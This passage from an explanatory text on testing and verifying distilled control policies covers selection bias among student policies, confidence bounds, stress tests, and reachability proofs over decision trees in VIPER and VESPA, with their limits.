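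Matched comparisons are also possible with real robots. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol in which researchers test all policies from the same initial conditions, in random order and without knowing which policy is running. It uses 50 trials per task on hardware and 200 in simulation. Fifty trials may be enough to compare how often robots complete a task, but even with no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

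### The luckiest of ten students

DAgger and VIPER produce a new student in every round, and the engineer then selects one. Suppose ten students all have a true failure rate of 2 per cent, and the engineer tests each on 50 drives. Each student has a probability of $0.98^{50}$, or 36 per cent, of a clean record. The probability that at least one of the ten has a clean record is

$$1 - (1 - 0.364)^{10} \approx 0.99 .$$

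The engineer will therefore almost certainly find a student with no crashes, although it is no safer than the other nine.

Selection also makes the confidence bound unreliable. For one student chosen in advance, 50 clean drives give an upper bound of 5.8 per cent on the failure rate. If ten students all had a true failure rate of 6 per cent, this bound would be wrong for any student that completed 50 clean drives. Each student would have a 4.5 per cent chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one would is 37 per cent. With 80 students, the number VIPER produced for Pong, that chance would be about 98 per cent.

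The simplest remedy is to choose the student first and then test it on new episodes. For the same reason, *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026), a paper on motion planning under uncertainty, states its failure bound for one fixed policy. In the earlier exclusion loop, the drives that determine whether a student meets `f_final` are part of the selection, so the final report needs a separate set of drives.

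An engineer who can't run a fresh test can use a stricter confidence level instead. To keep the total risk of error at 5 per cent for ten students, the engineer allows each bound a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, which raises the bound after 50 clean drives from 5.8 to 10.1 per cent. A fresh test of 300 clean drives would give a bound of 1 per cent, so it is usually the better use of the testing budget.

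The selection can also use its drives more efficiently. Abdelzad and colleagues repeatedly discard the worse half of their candidate trees and double the number of rollouts for the rest. They rank the trees by how long each one follows the teacher, but the same procedure works with failure rates. It concentrates testing on the most promising students, although the winner still needs a fresh test.

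A test set is no longer fresh once the engineer acts on its result. If the chosen student fails and the engineer tests the runner-up on the same drives, those drives have become part of the selection process. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in AI agents that repeatedly judge changes to themselves on the same benchmark.

### Harder conditions and deliberate searches

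A failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a student crashes in 10 per cent of its passes through an icy bend and nowhere else. If 8 per cent of drives include the bend, the failure rate is 0.8 per cent. In a cold winter, when 40 per cent of drives include it, the rate rises to 4 per cent even though the student has not changed.

The engineer can measure the failure rate more accurately by testing the bend more often. In 1,000 ordinary drives, about 80 pass through the bend, and the estimated failure rate has a standard error of about 0.28 percentage points. If 500 of the 1,000 drives pass through it instead, the engineer can multiply the crash rate there by 0.08 to get the rate for ordinary traffic. The standard error falls to about 0.11 points, and the engineer can use the same tests to estimate the rate for winter.

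Sensors and actuators need similar tests. GS and colleagues added random errors to their policies' observations and executed actions. On the car task, errors scaled to 5 per cent of each measurement's range raised the share of episodes over the safety budget from 3.7 to 18.5 per cent for the policy trained with a cost limit. For the policy trained without one, the share fell from 19.5 to 14.6 per cent, so the cost limit no longer gave an advantage. Both policies also failed their task in most episodes. Errors twice as large in the actions alone made little difference. Each algorithm had only one training run, so the results may not apply to the algorithms in general, but they show that a policy can lose its safety advantage outside the conditions in which it trained.

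GS and colleagues also tested delayed actions, changes in mass and friction, and small disturbances chosen to cause failure. They then mapped the range of noise under which the failure bound stayed below 5 per cent. Because each map contains several tests, they used stricter confidence levels, just as when testing several students.

Random testing may still miss rare failures, so an engineer should also search for them. One way is to take the test drive with the smallest margin, change its starting state slightly, and keep the change if the margin shrinks. Repeating this may lead to a crash that random starts would almost never reveal. The engineer can't use this search to estimate how common such crashes are, because it selects for the worst cases. The drives it finds make good training data, but once the student has trained on them, passing the same tests is weak evidence of safety.

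### How a tree's splits make proof possible

A proof can cover every starting state, including ones that no test would sample. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about single decisions from proofs about what happens over many steps.

To check the safety of a single decision, the engineer specifies a set of states and the actions that the policy must never choose in them. In the overtaking task, for example, the policy must never move left when a car is alongside on the left. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box in the state space, because every test compares one number with a threshold. The engineer therefore only has to check whether any "move left" leaf overlaps the states where a car is alongside on the left. A small tree that never tests the left-lane gap will generally fail this check, because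 its "move left" leaves cover all values of that gap.

The same check is much harder for a neural network. Marzari and colleagues explain that an exact solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster programs compute a range guaranteed to contain the network's outputs, and split the input region into smaller parts if the range is too wide to settle the question.

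Some programs map all the states in which a policy chooses an unsafe action. In one benchmark that the survey reports, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one covered 90.5 per cent of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. An engineer could use such a map to decide where to collect more near misses.

A series of actions can lead to a crash even if each one is permitted, so the verification program must check sequences as well as single decisions. For this it needs a model of how the state changes. The program takes a box containing all possible starting states, splits it according to the decision tree's tests, and applies the tree's chosen action to each piece.

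Take the earlier toy tree, which brakes if the gap is below 30 metres and otherwise holds its speed. Suppose the gap is between 28 and 34 metres and the closing speed is between 10 and 12 metres per second. The tree's test divides this box at 30 metres:

| Piece | Action | Gap after 0.2 seconds | Closing speed after 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from 28 to just under 30 m | Brake | 25.6 to 28 m | 9 to 11 m/s |
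| Gap from 30 to 34 m | Hold speed | 27.6 to 32 m | 10 to 12 m/s |

The program then repeats the process with both new boxes. If no box ever includes a gap of zero, no starting state in the original box leads to a collision within the steps covered.

The new boxes are slightly too large. The braking box includes a gap of 28 metres with a closing speed of 11, but a car still 28 metres away must have been closing at 10 before braking reduced that to 9. Because the boxes include everything that can happen and some things that can't, a "safe" result is a proof, but an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm.

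The number of boxes can also grow quickly. If every box splits in two at every step, there are more than a million after 20 steps. König and colleagues' program discards duplicates and any box that lies inside another with the same action, without affecting the result. It can also use *zonotopes*, symmetrical shapes with slanted sides that preserve the relation between gap and speed. Zonotopes follow linear dynamics exactly, but the tree's straight cuts don't generally divide them into smaller zonotopes, so the program has to enclose each piece in a slightly larger shape.

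### What VIPER's proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues used their VIPER trees to demonstrate three kinds of proof. Each rests on different assumptions.

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" had no model of the dynamics of Atari Pong, so it tested the policy's *robustness* instead. A policy is robust at a state if small changes in the measurements don't change its action. At five random states, the largest change that was certain to leave the 769-node tree's action the same ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, in the units of the game's measurements. Each calculation took under 3 seconds, whereas a verification program for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Robustness doesn't show that the action is right, since a tree that always moved the paddle up would be perfectly robust and would still lose.

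The proof for toy Pong comes much closer to a safety guarantee. A ball bounces without friction around a closed screen, and the player loses if the paddle at the bottom misses it. VIPER's 31-node tree played this game perfectly. To prove that it would never lose, Bastani and colleagues only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the proof covers a game of any length. It assumes that the ball's vertical speed never falls below a set minimum.

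The solver found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle moved back and forth and missed it. The researchers repaired this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that case or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved in under 5 seconds that the tree would never lose. Lengthening the paddle changes the game instead of the policy, which may not be an option in a real system.

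On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used a linear approximation of the dynamics to prove that a tree would keep the pole up for ten steps. They also wanted to prove *stability*, meaning that the pole returns to upright after a small disturbance. The reward only required the pole not to fall too far, so the original network and its tree both had perfect scores even though neither was stable.

The researchers therefore replaced the teacher with a controller from control theory that is designed to be stable. They extracted a three-node tree from it, with linear formulas instead of fixed actions at the leaves. They proved this tree stable if each of the four state variables starts within 0.03 of its target, a narrower range than the 0.05 in their ten-step proof. The stability proof also approximates the dynamics, but more accurately.

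Ten steps is a very short horizon for checking safety. All three high-scoring VIPER trees passed the ten-step check, but König and colleagues found failures when they tested over a longer horizon. They used VIPER to extract 21 new cart-pole trees with between 2 and 128 leaves. They could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and they found real failures in 20.

### VESPA: training from counterexamples

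König and colleagues propose VESPA, a method for improving the student when a safety proof fails. It uses the states where verification failed as new starting points for training.

1. Calculate the reachable boxes step by step until one of them includes a violation or the program reaches the horizon.
2. From each box that includes a violation, work backwards through the recorded actions to find an earlier region that leads to it.
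3. Fine-tune the tree by reinforcement learning, with half of the episodes starting in these regions and half in the usual starting states.
4. Verify the new tree. Keep it if the proof covers at least as many steps as before, and repeat the process until the proof is complete.

Step 2 has to go back to before the violation because training from the violation would be too late to prevent it. For cart-pole, the researchers go back ten steps.

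VESPA was tested on cart-pole and on mountain car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The baseline was an otherwise identical loop that started every training episode in the usual way. All the trees were trained directly with reinforcement learning, without a teacher.

| Result | Before fine-tuning | VESPA | Same loop, usual starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car: full proofs | 0 of 60 runs | 53 of 60 runs | 46 of 60 runs |
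| Mountain car: share of the starting range with a proof | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Cart-pole: full proofs for 200 steps | 0 of 48 runs | 0 of 48 runs | 0 of 48 runs |
| Cart-pole: mean steps with a proof | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: mean return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |

The 53 proofs for mountain car show that the tree always reaches the top within 200 steps, so they prove success at the task rather than avoidance of a hazard. For that task, the researchers also accepted a new tree only if its proof was complete or covered more of the starting range.

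Counterexamples explain only part of the improvement, since the loop without them produced 46 full proofs. When runs were paired by starting tree and random seed, VESPA's proofs covered more of the starting range in 13 pairs, less in 5, and the same amount in 42. The 60 runs came from only six distinct policies, so they give less information than 60 independent runs would.

On cart-pole, the counterexamples mainly made progress faster. VESPA's proofs reached an average of 85 steps after two rounds of fine-tuning, while the comparison loop needed ten rounds. But 40 of VESPA's 48 runs ended because the verification program ran out of memory, so it is unknown how many steps those trees stay safe. The drop in return may be because fine-tuning episodes ended after 200 steps, while the return counts up to 500 steps. An engineer who proves a policy safe over a short horizon should therefore also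 check how it behaves after that horizon.

In distillation, an engineer could instead have the teacher label states from the counterexample regions found in step 2 and add the labeled states to the DAgger data. Each region would supply near misses that the current student may actually reach, unlike some of the synthetic states in earlier methods. The engineer would first have to check that the teacher can still avoid the violation from those states. König and colleagues did not test this version.

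A proof about a student tree does not cover the teacher network. Abdelzad and colleagues criticise earlier work that verified a tree but gave the impression that it had verified the original network. If an engineer deploys the network, a proof about the tree applies only while both choose the same actions. To prolong this agreement, Abdelzad and colleagues train the tree only on the part of each rollout before the first disagreement, plus one more step. On cart-pole, mountain car and Pong, their trees followed the network for longer than cloned trees did. An engineer who deploys the tree doesn't need this agreement, because the proof is about the tree.

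### What a proof leaves out

The earlier toy proof no longer guaranteed the car's safety when its brakes were weaker than in the model. Allowing for a range of braking strengths makes the boxes larger, so the program needs more memory and raises more false alarms. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists unknown or changing dynamics and rare events over long periods as open problems.

Sensing errors can invalidate the same proof even if the car behaves as expected. In the toy example, the car stops closing on the one ahead with 3 metres to spare. If the sensor reports every gap as 4 metres too large, the tree starts braking 4 metres too late, and the cars collide. A one-step delay between deciding and braking would also use up the 3 metres. The engineer has to include sensor errors and delays in the model, and may have to make the tree brake earlier.

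The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. A proof that the car never hits the vehicle ahead does not rule out a collision with a vehicle beside it, and a car that never moves would satisfy the rule. The engineer should therefore write separate rules for each known hazard and for completing the journey.

These limits are much more severe for language models, because no one can reliably model what a user will write next. Marzari and colleagues add that these models' networks contain operations that violate the assumptions of many verification methods. Engineers have to rely mainly on tests when the student is a language model.

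For a control policy, tests can also check the assumptions behind a proof. If the proof rules out collisions whenever the brakes, sensors and traffic stay within certain limits, collisions can occur only in drives that break at least one limit, so the collision rate is at most the share of such drives. If 300 independent drives under normal conditions all stay within the limits, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that this share is below about 1 per cent. Many of these measurements, such as braking strength and sensor error, don't require the student to drive.
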